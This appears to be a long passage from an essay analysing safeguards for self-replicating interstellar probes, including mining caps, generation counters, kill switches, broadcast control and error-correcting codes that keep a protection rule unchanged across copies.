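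Elvis and Milligan base their growth rate on world iron production, which rose about a thousandfold between 1800 and 1994. That is ten doublings of roughly 20 years each, or 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, industry in space would reach the one-eighth mark in about 400 years. Three more doublings would use up the rest, so it would then have 60 years in which to stop growing. The 400-year figure seems to assume that mining in space begins at about the scale of Earth's iron industry today. If it began a thousand times smaller, it would reach the mark 200 years later but would still have only 60 years to stop. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but Elvis and Milligan calculate that using it would add only about 60 years.

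A limit of one eighth still allows a great deal of mining, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. The limit applies to the total, so heavy mining in one place can be offset by taking less elsewhere. A stricter limit, such as a sixteenth or a thirty-second, was rejected because small errors in the growth rate become large errors in the predicted date, and people who had heard false warnings might ignore the real one.

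A limit of one-eighth is far too high for a probe that takes a fixed amount and leaves. An eighth of the asteroid belt contains enough material for more than 500 billion of Freitas's probes, not counting fuel, which is more than one for every star in the Galaxy. Such a probe has no growing economy to slow down, and Elvis and Milligan would drop the rule for anyone who had stopped growing or could reliably slow their growth.

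If the brake fails, a limit of one-eighth of the belt is too late. Ellery's factories double about every 3.8 months, so they would go from an eighth of the belt to all of it in eleven months. A warning sent at the one-eighth mark would take more than four years to reach the nearest star. With Freitas's slower factory, three doublings take 156 years, which is long enough to ask the builders and get an answer only if they live within 78 light-years. The useful part of the proposal is its method of working out how long stopping takes and setting the limit that far ahead. A probe that nobody can contact has to stop itself, and its limit can be close to the amount of material needed for one visit.

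### Mass, fraction or ban

Designers could write such a limit as a fixed mass per visit. About a million tonnes of finished material and 60 billion tonnes of digging would cover Freitas's factory and one offspring. The probe could check this by weighing its own loads, without data on the rest of the system. But if each new probe counted as a new visit, a factory that built one every 500 years would dig through more than a tenth of a moon 100 km across in a million years. An offspring could also move to the next moon and start again with a new allowance. The allowance should therefore cover all the digging and building that a probe and its descendants ever do in that system.

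A limit set as a fraction of each system's material would adjust to what is there, so a probe would take less from a poor system. But the probe would first need an inventory, and Elvis and Milligan note that at the present rate of launches, visiting the Solar System's nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years. The limit also depends on what counts as exploitable, since including the gas giants would make the total about a million times larger than the asteroid belt. A millionth of the belt would cover the ore for 40 of Freitas's probes, while a billionth would not cover the ore for one, although it contains as much material as more than 4,000 finished probes.

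The third option is to ban mining on certain bodies. This fits how many conservationists already think. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a group of proposals that aim to care for the whole planet or moon and treat it as the unit to which life belongs. A probe can follow a ban without tracking how much it takes, because it only has to identify the body it is on. However, a ban does not limit mining elsewhere, and it may rule out the only good source of some element.

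These limits work better together. A ban can protect the bodies that matter most, and a fixed cap on mass can limit digging on the others. A fractional cap is useful mainly as an extra check for small systems, where the fixed mass might be a large share of the material there.

### Several lineages in one system

All three limits depend on the probe knowing what others have already taken. If unrelated civilisations launch probes, or if branches of one lineage lose contact, a new arrival may have no record of earlier visits. It could look for old mines, but Ellery argues that signs of processing on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from natural features, because an efficient replicator recycles its waste, the clays it leaves resemble natural ones, and many asteroids are already piles of rubble. Taking fuel leaves even less trace. Detecting that one of his starships had filled its tanks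 at Jupiter would require measuring the planet's helium-3 to about one part in a trillion.

If the limit is a fixed mass, each new arrival takes the full allowance, so the total grows with the number of visits and has no upper limit. A limit set as a fraction fails faster. If each lineage takes an eighth of what it finds, five lineages remove almost half of the material and 20 remove 93 per cent. If each instead works out how much the system had originally and takes an eighth of that, eight lineages empty it without any of them breaking the rule.

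A ban on mining certain bodies works over repeated visits only if every lineage of probes has the same list. One lineage might spare the four largest asteroids because they are unusual and mine the small ones. Another might mine the four largest and spare the small ones, since the four hold about half of the belt's mass and, as Elvis and Milligan say, would be prime targets for extraction. If both lineages visited, no asteroids would be spared.

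Designers could reduce depletion by repeated visits if they set a minimum for what must remain in a system, instead of limiting what each visitor takes. For example, a probe might have to leave a system if its asteroids total less than 10^21 kg. It could estimate the current mass from the motions of the planets and larger asteroids, without knowing who took the rest. The minimum would also exclude some systems that never had that much material, which does little harm if there are plenty of others. Visitors could still reduce a rich system to the minimum, and two lineages that arrived together could take it below that. The rule would restrain only lineages that follow it, but they would not need to share any records.

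### Harm to a living world from mining elsewhere

Taking one probe's worth of metal would not noticeably disturb a planet's orbit. Ellery cites a scheme for moving Earth away from the Sun that would need about a million flybys of a 10^19 kg asteroid. The danger comes from moving the material. Ellery proposes landing metallic asteroids gently on a large moon to supply what the moon lacks. If an asteroid the size of Freitas's unfuelled probe missed and hit a neighbouring planet, it could dig a crater like Meteor Crater, a local disaster. A comet big enough to fuel that probe would be at least five times as wide as the object usually blamed for killing the dinosaurs.

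The choice of factory site therefore matters a great deal. Ellery thinks the best base is a large moon of a rocky planet in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star where liquid water is possible. For a protection rule, this is about the worst place, because the planet the moon orbits is the one most likely to have life. Freitas's choice, a small moon of a giant planet, is much safer. The limit proposed earlier, which keeps everything a probe moves at least a million kilometres from any planet it hasn't cleared, would rule out Ellery's site in most such cases.

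Mining also makes debris. Dust from one factory is probably a minor problem, since asteroids produce dust all the time by colliding. Larger pieces can stay in orbit for millions of years, and some may cross the path of a living planet. A probe can avoid most of this risk by digging on a moon and leaving its waste there, rather than breaking up a small asteroid or a comet.

A limit on material should come with a limit on how much of a planet's light the machines may intercept. Each of Ellery's factories needs two megawatts, which he equates to a solar array 100 metres square. Arrays for 1.5 million factories would cover 15,000 square kilometres and, even if all of them were directly between Earth and the Sun, would block only about 0.01 per cent of the light. After nine more triplings, which would take four and a half years, the arrays would be larger than Earth's disc. Blocking about 2 per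 cent of sunlight would cool Earth roughly as much as doubling its carbon dioxide would warm it, so the machines could harm a living world well before they ran short of rock. Ellery prefers nuclear power, which would not block sunlight.

A native civilisation might later want what the probes took. One visit would deprive it of almost nothing, except perhaps the richest deposits of a rare element. The effect of many visits depends on whether its economy keeps growing. By Elvis and Milligan's arithmetic, an economy growing at 3.5 per cent a year would lose only 20 years of growth if half the belt were already gone, and 60 years if seven eighths were. Heavy extraction would do more harm to a civilisation that had learned to stop growing, which would lose half or more of everything it could ever have used.

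### Paying with an artefact

In 2022 Ellery assumed that taking a system's resources is ethical if nobody is using them, if the place is biologically barren, or if the probe negotiates a trade with the inhabitants. Read literally, the first condition would permit mining a moon that had microbes but no civilisation. He also equated barren with tectonically inactive, a much weaker test than the clearance procedures discussed earlier.

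By 2025 Ellery had added compensation for the materials a probe takes. If there are inhabitants, the probe could offer them information, space habitats, energy or transport. If there are none, which he considers the most likely case, it could leave an artefact for any intelligent species that evolves later. The most valuable artefact would be a universal constructor, a machine that can build any other machine, including itself. He would bury it on a moon among metal from an asteroid impact, so that only a species already capable of large-scale mining there would find it. If it was worth more to the finders than the materials the probe had used, the difference would be a gift.

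He argues for this partly from animal behaviour. Capuchin monkeys react badly when a companion gets a better reward, and chimpanzees try to even out such differences, so he thinks a sense of fair trade is evolved and not just cultural. This is weak evidence about extraterrestrials, which would have evolved separately.

Compensation answers the objection that a later civilisation will be worse off, provided the artefact leaves it better off than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can ask permission from people who will not exist for a billion years. Governments sometimes take land without the owner's agreement and pay compensation, and many people accept this, but a court can review the amount. Here the taker decides what the material was worth and what the other side would like in return. Where inhabitants already exist, they could be asked, so a probe that mines first and compensates them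 afterwards ignores their right to refuse.

The buried machine would also compensate only some of those affected. Microbes and animals would get nothing from it, and neither would a civilisation that never mines its moon, although that civilisation may have suffered from the debris. The gift is dangerous because a universal constructor would let its finders start runaway replication, perhaps before they had thought about how to prevent it. Ellery observes that gifts create strong social pressure to give something back, which makes this one look less generous because its recipients never asked for it.

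It would be safer to compensate the inhabitants with information, including an exact account of what the probe took, from where and when. This would not secure their consent either, but it would let them judge the loss for themselves and give later probes a record they otherwise lack. However, the two uses require different locations. Ellery wants the artefact hidden until a species is advanced enough to dig it up, while a record for other probes has to be easy to find from orbit.

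## Limiting the number of copies

Repeated doubling lends some support to Sagan and Newman's 1983 warning that unchecked probes could consume the Galaxy. The Galaxy's stars and gas have a mass of roughly 10^41 kg. If a one-gram machine and its descendants doubled in number every generation, they would match that mass after about 150 generations. Heavier machines would need fewer generations. Freitas's probe, at 560,000 tonnes without fuel, would need about 107 if the population doubled each time, or 68 if each probe had two offspring, so the population tripled.

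Exploring the Galaxy takes far fewer generations of probes than consuming it. Not counting fuel, the 282 billion probes that exist after 24 triplings would have less than a tenth of the mass of our asteroid belt. Designers would have to make the copying stop at that point.

### Replies to Sagan and Newman

The calculation depends on how fast the probes copy themselves, and Centauri Dreams notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate than Tipler had. Freitas replied in 1983 that the lack of visible damage to the Galaxy rules out only civilisations with rapacious, highly visible technology. He may be right about aliens, but engineers cannot use his argument to stop a probe.

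According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Tipler had already conceded the danger in the paper that Sagan and Newman were answering. His solution was to build the probes so that any mutant would be stillborn. Wiley also compares the risk with that of cancer. Exploring the Galaxy takes about 100 billion copyings, while a human body undergoes about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many. If probes were only as reliable as cells, the risk for the whole programme would be about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk of cancer. Perhaps four people in ten develop cancer at some point, which would put the programme's risk at about four in a million.

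The comparison leaves out the immune system, which may destroy a cell that starts to multiply. A runaway probe would be light-years from anything that could stop it. Wiley is also defending a particular kind of probe, at least as intelligent as a person and built by a civilisation more than 1,000 years ahead of ours. He thinks Sagan and Newman had in mind a civilisation slightly ahead of ours that recklessly added self-replication to a probe much like today's. Ellery's design, with its printed vacuum tubes, looks much more like the probe Wiley attributes to Sagan and Newman.

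Physical limits would slow runaway replication. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that a population cannot spread faster than its members travel. In an illustrative case, probes multiply by 2.7 every 500 years and fly at a tenth of light speed, among stars as densely packed as those near the Sun. Travel becomes the limit after about 8,000 years, when the probes have reached some 9 million stars within 800 light-years. The number of occupied stars then grows only with the cube of time, and more slowly still once the probes reach the edges of the Galaxy's thin disc. Crowding would also slow replication on a moon. If hexagonal factories spread side by side over the surface, exponential growth stops after five generations, because only the factories at the edge still have room for a copy beside them.

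Neither limit would help much. The 150 generations would take far longer than the building alone, but probes replicating out of control and travelling at a tenth of light speed could still cross the Galaxy in about a million years.

Some writers expect faults to limit the number of probes. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes would prey on the others. Wiley answers that predators couldn't catch the leading probes, which are always heading outwards at full speed, because predators must also stop to copy themselves. Other papers claim that every lineage must fail after a certain number of generations. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, reviews that claim in light of likely growth rates, propulsion and motives, and concludes that probes may spread freely across the Galaxy if the initial conditions are favourable.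 If he is right, designers can't count on breakdowns to cap the population. Even if every lineage must fail, nobody could predict which generation would be the last.

### Ellery's generation counter

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a generation counter for machines that works like the limit on cell division in humans. Each time a human cell divides, the caps on the ends of its chromosomes, called telomeres, lose 50 to 200 base pairs of DNA. After about 50 divisions, a number known as the Hayflick limit, the telomeres are too short and the cell stops dividing.

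Ellery would store the machine's instructions in magnetic core memory, where each bit is the direction of magnetisation of a small ring. The Apollo spacecraft used this kind of memory, which resists radiation well but is bulky. The densest version Ellery describes holds 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so Freitas's plan of 9 trillion bits would fill a cube about 150 metres on each side. A probe would need a much shorter plan or a denser memory, which Ellery calls conjectural.

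The counter is a tail of blank memory cells attached to this store, with one cell for each permitted round of copying. In every round, the machine goes through four steps:

1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter controls how many offspring the parent builds in this round, normally two.
3. The parent builds a blank memory for the offspring, with a tail as short as its own has just become.
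4. The parent copies its instructions into the blank memory.

Suppose the first probe has a tail of three cells. It removes one and builds two offspring, which makes three probes with two cells each. Repeating the process gives nine probes with one cell each, and then 27 with none. The 27 can keep exploring but can't copy themselves. The parent has to shorten its own tail because, unlike a dividing biological cell, it survives the copying. If it shortened only its offspring's tails, it could keep producing probes with two cells forever.

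A tail of n cells therefore allows 3^n probes in the final generation. With 13 cells that is about 1.6 million (Ellery gives 1.5 million), and with 24 it is 282 billion. Ellery's figure of 424 billion for 24 cells is the sum over all generations. A mistake in the length of the tail would matter more than these discrepancies, since one extra cell triples the final population.

Designers could also limit how long each probe reproduces. In Ellery's scheme, the founding probe copies itself in every round, so with 24 cells it builds 48 offspring. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an alternative in which each machine produces a single brood and then stops. With two offspring per brood, this gives seven machines after two rounds instead of nine, and about 34 million after 24 rounds instead of 282 billion. The population takes 37 rounds to pass 250 billion, but a probe that has produced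 its brood no longer needs a factory and could take it apart.

The tail limits copying only if nothing can lengthen it. In 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours, the cells have switched on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Most other tumours lengthen their telomeres by copying DNA from one to another, and a tumour under treatment can switch from the first method to the second. A probe is less protected than a healthy body cell, which normally keeps its telomerase switched off. The probe's factory makes memory cells for every offspring, so it always has the parts and tools to extend a tail, and only its program prevents it from doing so.

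Repair is also a problem, because a probe whose memory is wearing out has to move its instructions into new hardware, which is nearly the same operation as making an offspring's memory. If each repair uses up a cell, an old probe may become unable to reproduce before it has made any offspring. But if repairs don't use up cells, the designers have left a way to copy the instructions without shortening the tail.

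### The second counter

Ellery considers his counter reliable for one offspring per generation. To build two offspring with identical tails, the parent must go through steps 2 to 4 twice before it removes another cell, and something such as a toggle switch must count the passes. If the switch sticks, the parent keeps building offspring without returning to step 1. The tail still limits how many generations can follow, but nothing limits how many offspring each parent builds. Ellery compares this failure to cancer.

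A fault in one probe's switch would affect only the copies that probe made, whereas a fault in its instructions would pass to all its descendants. The limit on material in each system would help in both cases, because a parent that stayed in one place would soon use up the rock it was allowed to use.

Designers could avoid the problem by giving up the second counter and making every offspring use up one cell. The population would then double with each cell instead of tripling, so a Galaxy-wide programme would need 38 rounds of copying instead of 24, and a cap of about 1.5 million would need 20 or 21 instead of 13. Ellery prefers two offspring because the population grows faster, but he would gain little, because with factories as quick as his, the rate of spread depends mainly on travel time. The main drawback of the simpler design is that the instructions for a Galaxy-wide programme must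 survive 14 more rounds of copying.

As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in the machine's memory, to be released by a physical interrupt when the parent began a third pass. The virus would attack the stored connection weights of the neural networks that control the machine. It could set them all to zero, which would cut the connections in every circuit the machine printed afterwards. However, metals sometimes grow fine whiskers that could bridge the gaps. Ellery therefore suggests turning each network into a quine, a program whose only output is a copy of itself. A network that reproduces its own weights does other tasks badly, so the machine could no longer control the building of offspring.

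The weak point is the trigger, which needs an independent count of passes, because a virus that relied on the stuck switch would not detect the start of a third pass. The virus may also act too late to stop the parent, whose own circuits already exist as hardware, so the parent might go on digging up rock to build offspring that don't work. The virus would also have to be copied dozens of times without being used and still run correctly the first time it was needed. *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), an editorial published with Ellery's work, accepts that preventing runaway replication will take several layers of protection and says that these have yet to be explored.

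A biologist who commented on the Centauri Dreams article described a natural limit on copying that requires no counting. Some viruses that infect bacteria leave a dormant copy in certain cells, and proteins from that copy switch off any later virus that tries to infect the same cell. Similarly, probes could be designed never to copy themselves in a system that already had a probe. The number of stars would then cap the number of factories, however many generations passed. But a probe would have to detect an earlier arrival that might be broken or hidden, and two that arrived together might both classify the system as empty.

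### Withholding materials

The most thorough set of safeguards so far is for the Moon. Ellery and Eiben took their approach from the Royal Navy, which protects its ships from air attack with several layers of defence because any one of them may fail. Besides fixed neural weights, they considered these measures for a population of lunar replicators:

- A central factory makes all the machines, and the machines cannot copy themselves.
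- The machines can receive messages but not send any, so they can't pool their computing power.
- Earth supplies the sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, and can stop sending them.
- A depot at the lunar south pole controls the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid metal.
- Error-correcting codes keep the instructions from changing.

They reject the central factory as impractical because it gives up most of the advantages of self-replication. Their kill switches are the limits on the supply of salt and of the four metals. Without salt, the machines couldn't make clear glass, silicone plastics or the magnets for some of their motors, and they couldn't renew the chemical bath that extracts metal from ore. Without the four metals, they would have no tool steel, no cathodes for their vacuum tubes and no light sensors.

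Cutting off the salt would probably not stop every machine at once. Ellery and Eiben's chemistry recycles its salt, so a well-run population might continue for some time on what it had. It could not keep growing, though, because each new machine needs its own stock. Ellery and Eiben admit that a growing population would cause traffic jams at the depots, and that the salt switch would not work on Mars.

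Ellery later wrote that, of the kill switches and the error-correcting codes, only the codes would suit an interstellar probe. He does not explain why, but the reason seems clear. A kill switch works when someone controls a supply that the machines can't replace. Between the stars there is no depot, and the asteroids at each destination would provide the withheld metals and also salts, which Ellery expects to find in carbon-rich ones. (Fixed weights would also travel well, and he recommends them for probes elsewhere.)

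A probe could still carry a kill switch of its own if it depended on a part that only its builders could make. The first probe would take a stock of these parts and share them with its offspring, which would do the same, until none were left. Marinko treats imported parts as a defect that would end every lineage, but here that would be the purpose. If each probe needed one gram of them, a stock of 1.6 tonnes would allow 1.6 million probes. A stock for 282 billion would have a mass of 282,000 tonnes, half that of Freitas's probe without fuel. (These figures are illustrative.)

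Giving the probes a fixed supply of a part they can't make looks stronger than a copy counter, because a copying error or a stuck switch can't create more parts. But it is hard to be sure that a machine that can build almost anything will never learn to build that part, especially if its lineage lasts a million years.

### Instructions from home

Another way to control a replicator is to take away its description of itself. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas have recommended a design they call a broadcast architecture. The machines contain the equivalent of von Neumann's constructor but store no instructions. A central computer broadcasts each step to all of them, and copying stops when the broadcast ends. A machine that escapes is harmless because it can't build anything without the broadcast.

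In a laboratory the broadcast takes effect almost at once. Over interstellar distances it would be slower, but perhaps more feasible than it first seems, because the probe doesn't have to reply. At 1,000 bits per second, Freitas's entire plan would take about 285 years to send, less than the 500 years his factory needs to build one probe. If the builders died out or lost interest, the signal would stop and the lineage would end. A generation counter would still permit copies until its tail ran out.

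The light delay still weakens the control. A probe 1,000 light-years away would follow instructions sent 1,000 years earlier, and it would keep copying itself for 1,000 years after the builders switched off the transmitter. Somebody would also have to keep a powerful transmitter running throughout the exploration, which could last a million years or more. And a probe with enough memory could record the whole plan and replay it. To prevent that, designers would have to give the probe enough memory to run a factory and study a planet, but too little to store the plan.

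Merkle and Freitas's idea comes from nanotechnology, where researchers worried early about escaped replicators. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation in California, published safety guidelines requiring that artificial replicators be unable to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. An interstellar probe has to break that rule, because it would be useless unless it could land on an unprepared moon and copy itself using the rock there.

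The Foresight Institute's website has also published *Self-replicating machines and risk*, which is sceptical of using self-replication to judge danger. It compares two imaginary factories. The first turns simple chemicals such as acetylene into tiny building blocks and assembles them into products, but it can't copy itself because that would take perhaps 100 times as much machinery. The second only assembles ready-made blocks. It does maybe a tenth as much as the first, but it can copy itself easily. A hostile government would learn far more from the first, so the article concludes that the ability to self-replicate indicates almost nothing about risk.

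That conclusion goes too far when applied to accidents. The second factory is safe because it stops when its owner stops buying blocks, and the guideline is meant to preserve that condition. The risk of an accident depends on whether a replicator can run on what it finds around it. By that standard, an interstellar probe is about as risky as a replicator can be, since it can copy itself with only rock, gas, and sunlight or nuclear fuel.

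### Launching more probes from home

The builders could also make most of the copies themselves. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg imagined taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors, then using the power to launch probes directly to millions of other galaxies. Each probe would still have to copy itself after arriving, but nearly all trips between galaxies would start from the Solar System, so reaching the farthest galaxies would not require a long chain of copies.

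The same approach could work in our own Galaxy. The table assumes 250 billion stars, two offspring per generation and probes that fly past occupied systems.

| Probes launched from home | Stars each lineage must cover | Rounds of copying needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 billion | 24 |
| 1,000 | 250 million | 18 |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 12 |
| 1 billion | 250 | 6 |
| 250 billion | 1 | 0 |

Each thousandfold increase in the number of probes launched reduces the rounds of copying needed by about six. The reduction is much larger if probes can make only short hops. If the builders spread a million probes evenly across the Galaxy's disc, each would have a patch about 90 light-years wide and 1,000 light-years deep. With ten-light-year hops, a lineage starting in the middle of its patch could reach every star there in about 55 rounds, whereas one crossing the Galaxy from one side could need up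 to 10,000.

Tipler relied on copies to save money. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes him as saying that the builders need to pay for only a few probes, enough to make sure that one copies itself in another system. A billion of Freitas's probes would use up about 1 per cent of the helium-3 that Ellery thinks is accessible in Jupiter's atmosphere, and 250 billion would need more than all of it. A society would probably need self-replicating factories at home to build so many. But people could inspect those nearby factories and cut off their supplies, so the lunar kill switches would become useful again.

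Launching every probe directly would avoid copying, but each probe would age over a longer journey. A probe bound for the far side of the Galaxy at a tenth of light speed would travel for more than 500,000 years, and Marinko doubts that a machine can last for tens of thousands. It would also set out with observations of its target that were more than 50,000 years old. Staggering the launches would help with faults that show up early, because the builders could send probes to nearby stars first, wait for their reports, and correct the design before sending the rest. They could not do this with a single lineage already on its way.

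### Living worlds under a cap

Even a strict cap allows many visits to living worlds. Suppose Ellery's tail of 13 cells works perfectly, the 1.6 million probes spread out at random, and one system in a hundred has life. About 16,000 probes would then arrive in systems with a living world, and the cap would have no effect on what they do there.

Limiting the number of copies changes why a probe might do harm. If the population triples with each generation, two thirds of the probes belong to the last one. These have no cells left in their tails, so they never need to mine material for copies. But they can still land, drill and contaminate, and the worlds they visit may be the ones the builders most wanted to study.

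A cap is most useful when the protection rule fails. If a probe loses the rule but keeps its counter, the number of cells left in its tail limits how many probes without the rule can exist. Four cells allow at most 81, including the probe itself, and 12 allow about 531,000. If a probe loses the rule in the fourth round of 24, the limit is 3.5 billion.

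## Keeping the rule unchanged from copy to copy

A generation counter limits how many descendants a probe can have after it loses the protection rule, but it would be better if no probe lost the rule. The text of the rule would then have to stay unchanged through every copy, whether there are a couple of dozen or thousands. Evidence on whether this is possible comes from living cells, computer memory and arithmetic. Error rates without a named source are illustrative.

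### Mutant probes and cancer cells

The mutants that Sagan and Newman feared would multiply like a cancer or, as Wiley describes their objection, even destroy the world that launched their ancestors. A much smaller change would defeat a protection rule. A mutant could keep its counter, build only its two permitted offspring and still mine a living world. (As for mutants that prey on other probes, the simulations in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) suggest that many of their prey would survive.)

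Wiley's comparison with cell division puts the risk for the whole Galaxy at 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. He also points to ordinary computers, where uncorrected errors are very rare even though each bit in a memory chip is a small electric charge that leaks away and has to be recharged thousands of times a second. Evolution produced the cell's defences without foresight, and Wiley expects engineers to do better. He thinks a simple checksum, a short number calculated from the whole set of instructions, might be enough to make mutants stillborn, as Tipler wanted. If the offspring's checksum differs from the parent's, the instructions have changed, and the offspring never starts.

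Nicholson and Forgan say the comparison with cells is wrong, because one probe would probably have many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complex software. This could easily reverse Wiley's result. His margin is a factor of 100,000, so it disappears if a probe has 100,000 parts that can each go wrong as a cell can. With a million such parts, the programme would be riskier than a human body. Nicholson and Forgan still agree with Wiley that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes. They may well be right, but that is a prediction about what aliens would choose, and it doesn't show that the probes would be safe.

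Wiley also argues that an advanced probe would be intelligent enough to recognise a dangerously abnormal offspring. He suggests that if we can't imagine this cancer happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the Galaxy, we should not expect it of probes. An intelligent parent could be useful because it might notice faults that no designer had listed. But humans are a poor model for keeping a rule unchanged, because their laws and customs change a great deal in a thousand years, and those who live under the new ones often think them an improvement. Likewise, a parent probe that had already lost the rule would probably approve of offspring that lacked it too.

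### Wear without a changed bit

Even if every instruction stayed the same, the machines that carry them out might get worse. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, takes this idea from research on ageing cells. Ribosomes build proteins, including those in new ribosomes, so inaccurate ribosomes produce successors that are slightly less accurate still. Mathematical models from the 1970s showed that below a critical accuracy, quality falls from generation to generation until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that threshold, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a stable level.

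A probe's factory also builds its successor with tools that cut, weld and weigh imperfectly. Kowald illustrates the effect with what he calls a toy model. After n generations a probe retains a fraction S of its original function, and copying takes T years:

S(n) = q^n

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here q is the fraction of function that survives each copying, S_d is the level at which copying fails, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes that each copying loses 5 per cent of function and that probes cannot reproduce once their function falls to 10 per cent. He sets k so that the first copying takes 500 years. With stars five light-years apart and probes flying at a hundredth of light speed, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The lineage fails after 45 generations, within 225 light-years of its start.

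In Kowald's model, function can only decline, because q is always less than one. He admits that a probe above the threshold is possible in principle, but doubts that anyone would build it. Extra accuracy requires more inspection and equipment, which slow down each copying, and he guesses that builders who live a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars. But builders who cared enough to write a protection rule might also give the probes better tools. Even with Kowald's figures, the lineage could cross the Galaxy if it made 24 long hops instead of thousands of short ones. By the end it would retain 29 per cent of its function, and each copying would take about 2,200 years.

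Ellery replied in 2022 that error-correcting codes, extra data that let a machine detect and restore damaged parts of a message, could prevent the catastrophe. But that addresses a different problem, since Kowald says the decline happens without a single bit changing. Ellery's 2025 suggestion is more relevant, though he gives it only a sentence: precision measurement and calibration could maintain manufacturing quality. A worn factory will make inaccurate gauges, but it can check them against something that doesn't wear, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom. Tools can also produce parts more accurate than themselves. For example, engineers have long made very flat plates by grinding three rough ones against each other in pairs. So the decline is avoidable in principle, though nobody has shown that a closed factory can avoid it for 45 generations.

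Kowald's argument matters even if the lineage survives, because different parts of a probe may degrade at different rates. A probe needs working drills and furnaces to reproduce, but not a working life detector. If the detector loses 5 per cent of its sensitivity at each copying, it will have less than half its original sensitivity after 14 generations, and a probe with a perfect copy of the rule will start to clear inhabited worlds. Designers could guard against this by making the probe test its instruments on a known sample before each survey and clear nothing if the instruments fail.

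### How a code repairs a message

The simplest way to protect a text is to store it several times. If a machine stores each bit three times and one copy changes, the machine can correct it to match the other two. This triples the memory, so engineers usually prefer codes that use fewer extra bits. One of the simplest in Ellery and Eiben's review is the Hamming (7,4) code, which protects four bits of data with three check bits.

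Suppose four bits of the rule, A, B, C and D, are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The machine groups each check bit with three of these bits and sets it so that the group contains an even number of ones. Later, radiation changes C from 1 to 0.

| Check bit | Data bits in its group | Value of the check bit | Number of ones after C changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, D | 0 | Two, so the check passes |
| Y | A, C, D | 1 | Three, so the check fails |
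| Z | B, C, D | 0 | One, so the check fails |

C is the only bit that belongs to the groups of both Y and Z but not X, so the machine can tell that C is wrong and change it back. An error in any of the seven bits, including the check bits, would produce its own pattern of failures. However, the code can repair only one error at a time. If two bits change, the pattern is the same as for an error in a third bit, so the machine will change that correct bit and make the damage worse.

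Spacecraft use longer codes that can repair more errors. A Reed–Solomon code treats bits in groups, called symbols, so a burst of damage in one place counts as only a few errors. The version in the international standard for spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data, and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in each block. It would make Freitas's 9-trillion-bit plan about 14 per cent longer. The standard also nests this code with a second one for fast transmissions. Ellery and Eiben point out that designers can keep nesting codes to reach any error rate they want. The error rate falls exponentially as layers are added, while the memory needed grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

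### Error rates over 100 billion copyings

Ellery and Eiben give 10^-6, or one wrong bit in a million, as a typical error rate for spacecraft communications. They say that space systems routinely achieve 10^-9 and that 10^-15 would be desirable for self-replicating machines. The number of errors in a copy also depends on its length. A copy of Freitas's plan would contain about 9,000 wrong bits at 10^-9, while at 10^-15 only about one copy in 110 would contain any errors.

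The protection rule would be a small part of the plan. If it takes up a million bits, an error rate of 10^-15 per bit damages the rule in one copy in a billion. That would be excellent on the Moon, where Ellery and Eiben imagine a population of at most about a million machines. But exploring the Galaxy requires copying the plan about 100 billion times, which would damage the rule about 100 times.

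Let p be the probability that a copying produces a working probe without the rule. Over R copyings, the expected number of such probes is Rp. The table uses Wiley's figure of 10^11 for R.

| Probability of losing the rule at each copying | Expected number of losses | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 100 | Practically certain |
| 10^-11 | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 10^-13 | 0.01 | 1 per cent |

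Each loss of the rule can affect many probes, because the descendants of a probe without the rule also lack it. In a population that triples in each of 24 rounds, two thirds of the probes at the end of every round are new copies, so the average probe in the final population has 16 copyings in its ancestry. Each copying that loses the rule therefore results, on average, in about 16 probes without it at the end.

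The number of probes affected by a loss would vary enormously around that average. Two thirds of the losses would happen in the last round and affect one probe each, but a loss in the first round would affect 94 billion, a third of the Galaxy's probes. Designers should therefore check the earliest copies most carefully. If they built the first five generations in the Solar System, they could inspect all 243 probes before any of them left. A loss in the next round would still affect 387 million probes.

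Short hops make the problem worse because crossing the Galaxy then takes more copyings. If probes on the far side have 10,000 copyings in their ancestry, about one in 100,000 of them will lack the rule, even if p, the chance of losing it in each copying, is one in a billion.

### Damage that several copies share

For the most important instructions, Ellery and Eiben suggest storing five copies, like the five main computers on the Space Shuttle. Suppose that each copy has a probability q of being damaged during one generation, that damage to one has nothing to do with damage to the others, and that the probe follows the majority. The vote fails if at least three copies are damaged. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so when q is small the probability of failure is about

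P = 10q^3

If q is 10^-4, then P is 10^-11, or about one failure in 100 billion copyings. Over that many copyings, using three copies would lead to about 3,000 failures, and using seven would almost certainly lead to none.

The probe can reduce the risk further by comparing the copies often and repairing any that differ, much as a computer keeps recharging its memory, so that damage has less time to accumulate. If it makes 100 comparisons per generation, each copy has only a one in a million chance of damage between comparisons, and the probability of failure over the generation falls from 10^-11 to 10^-15.

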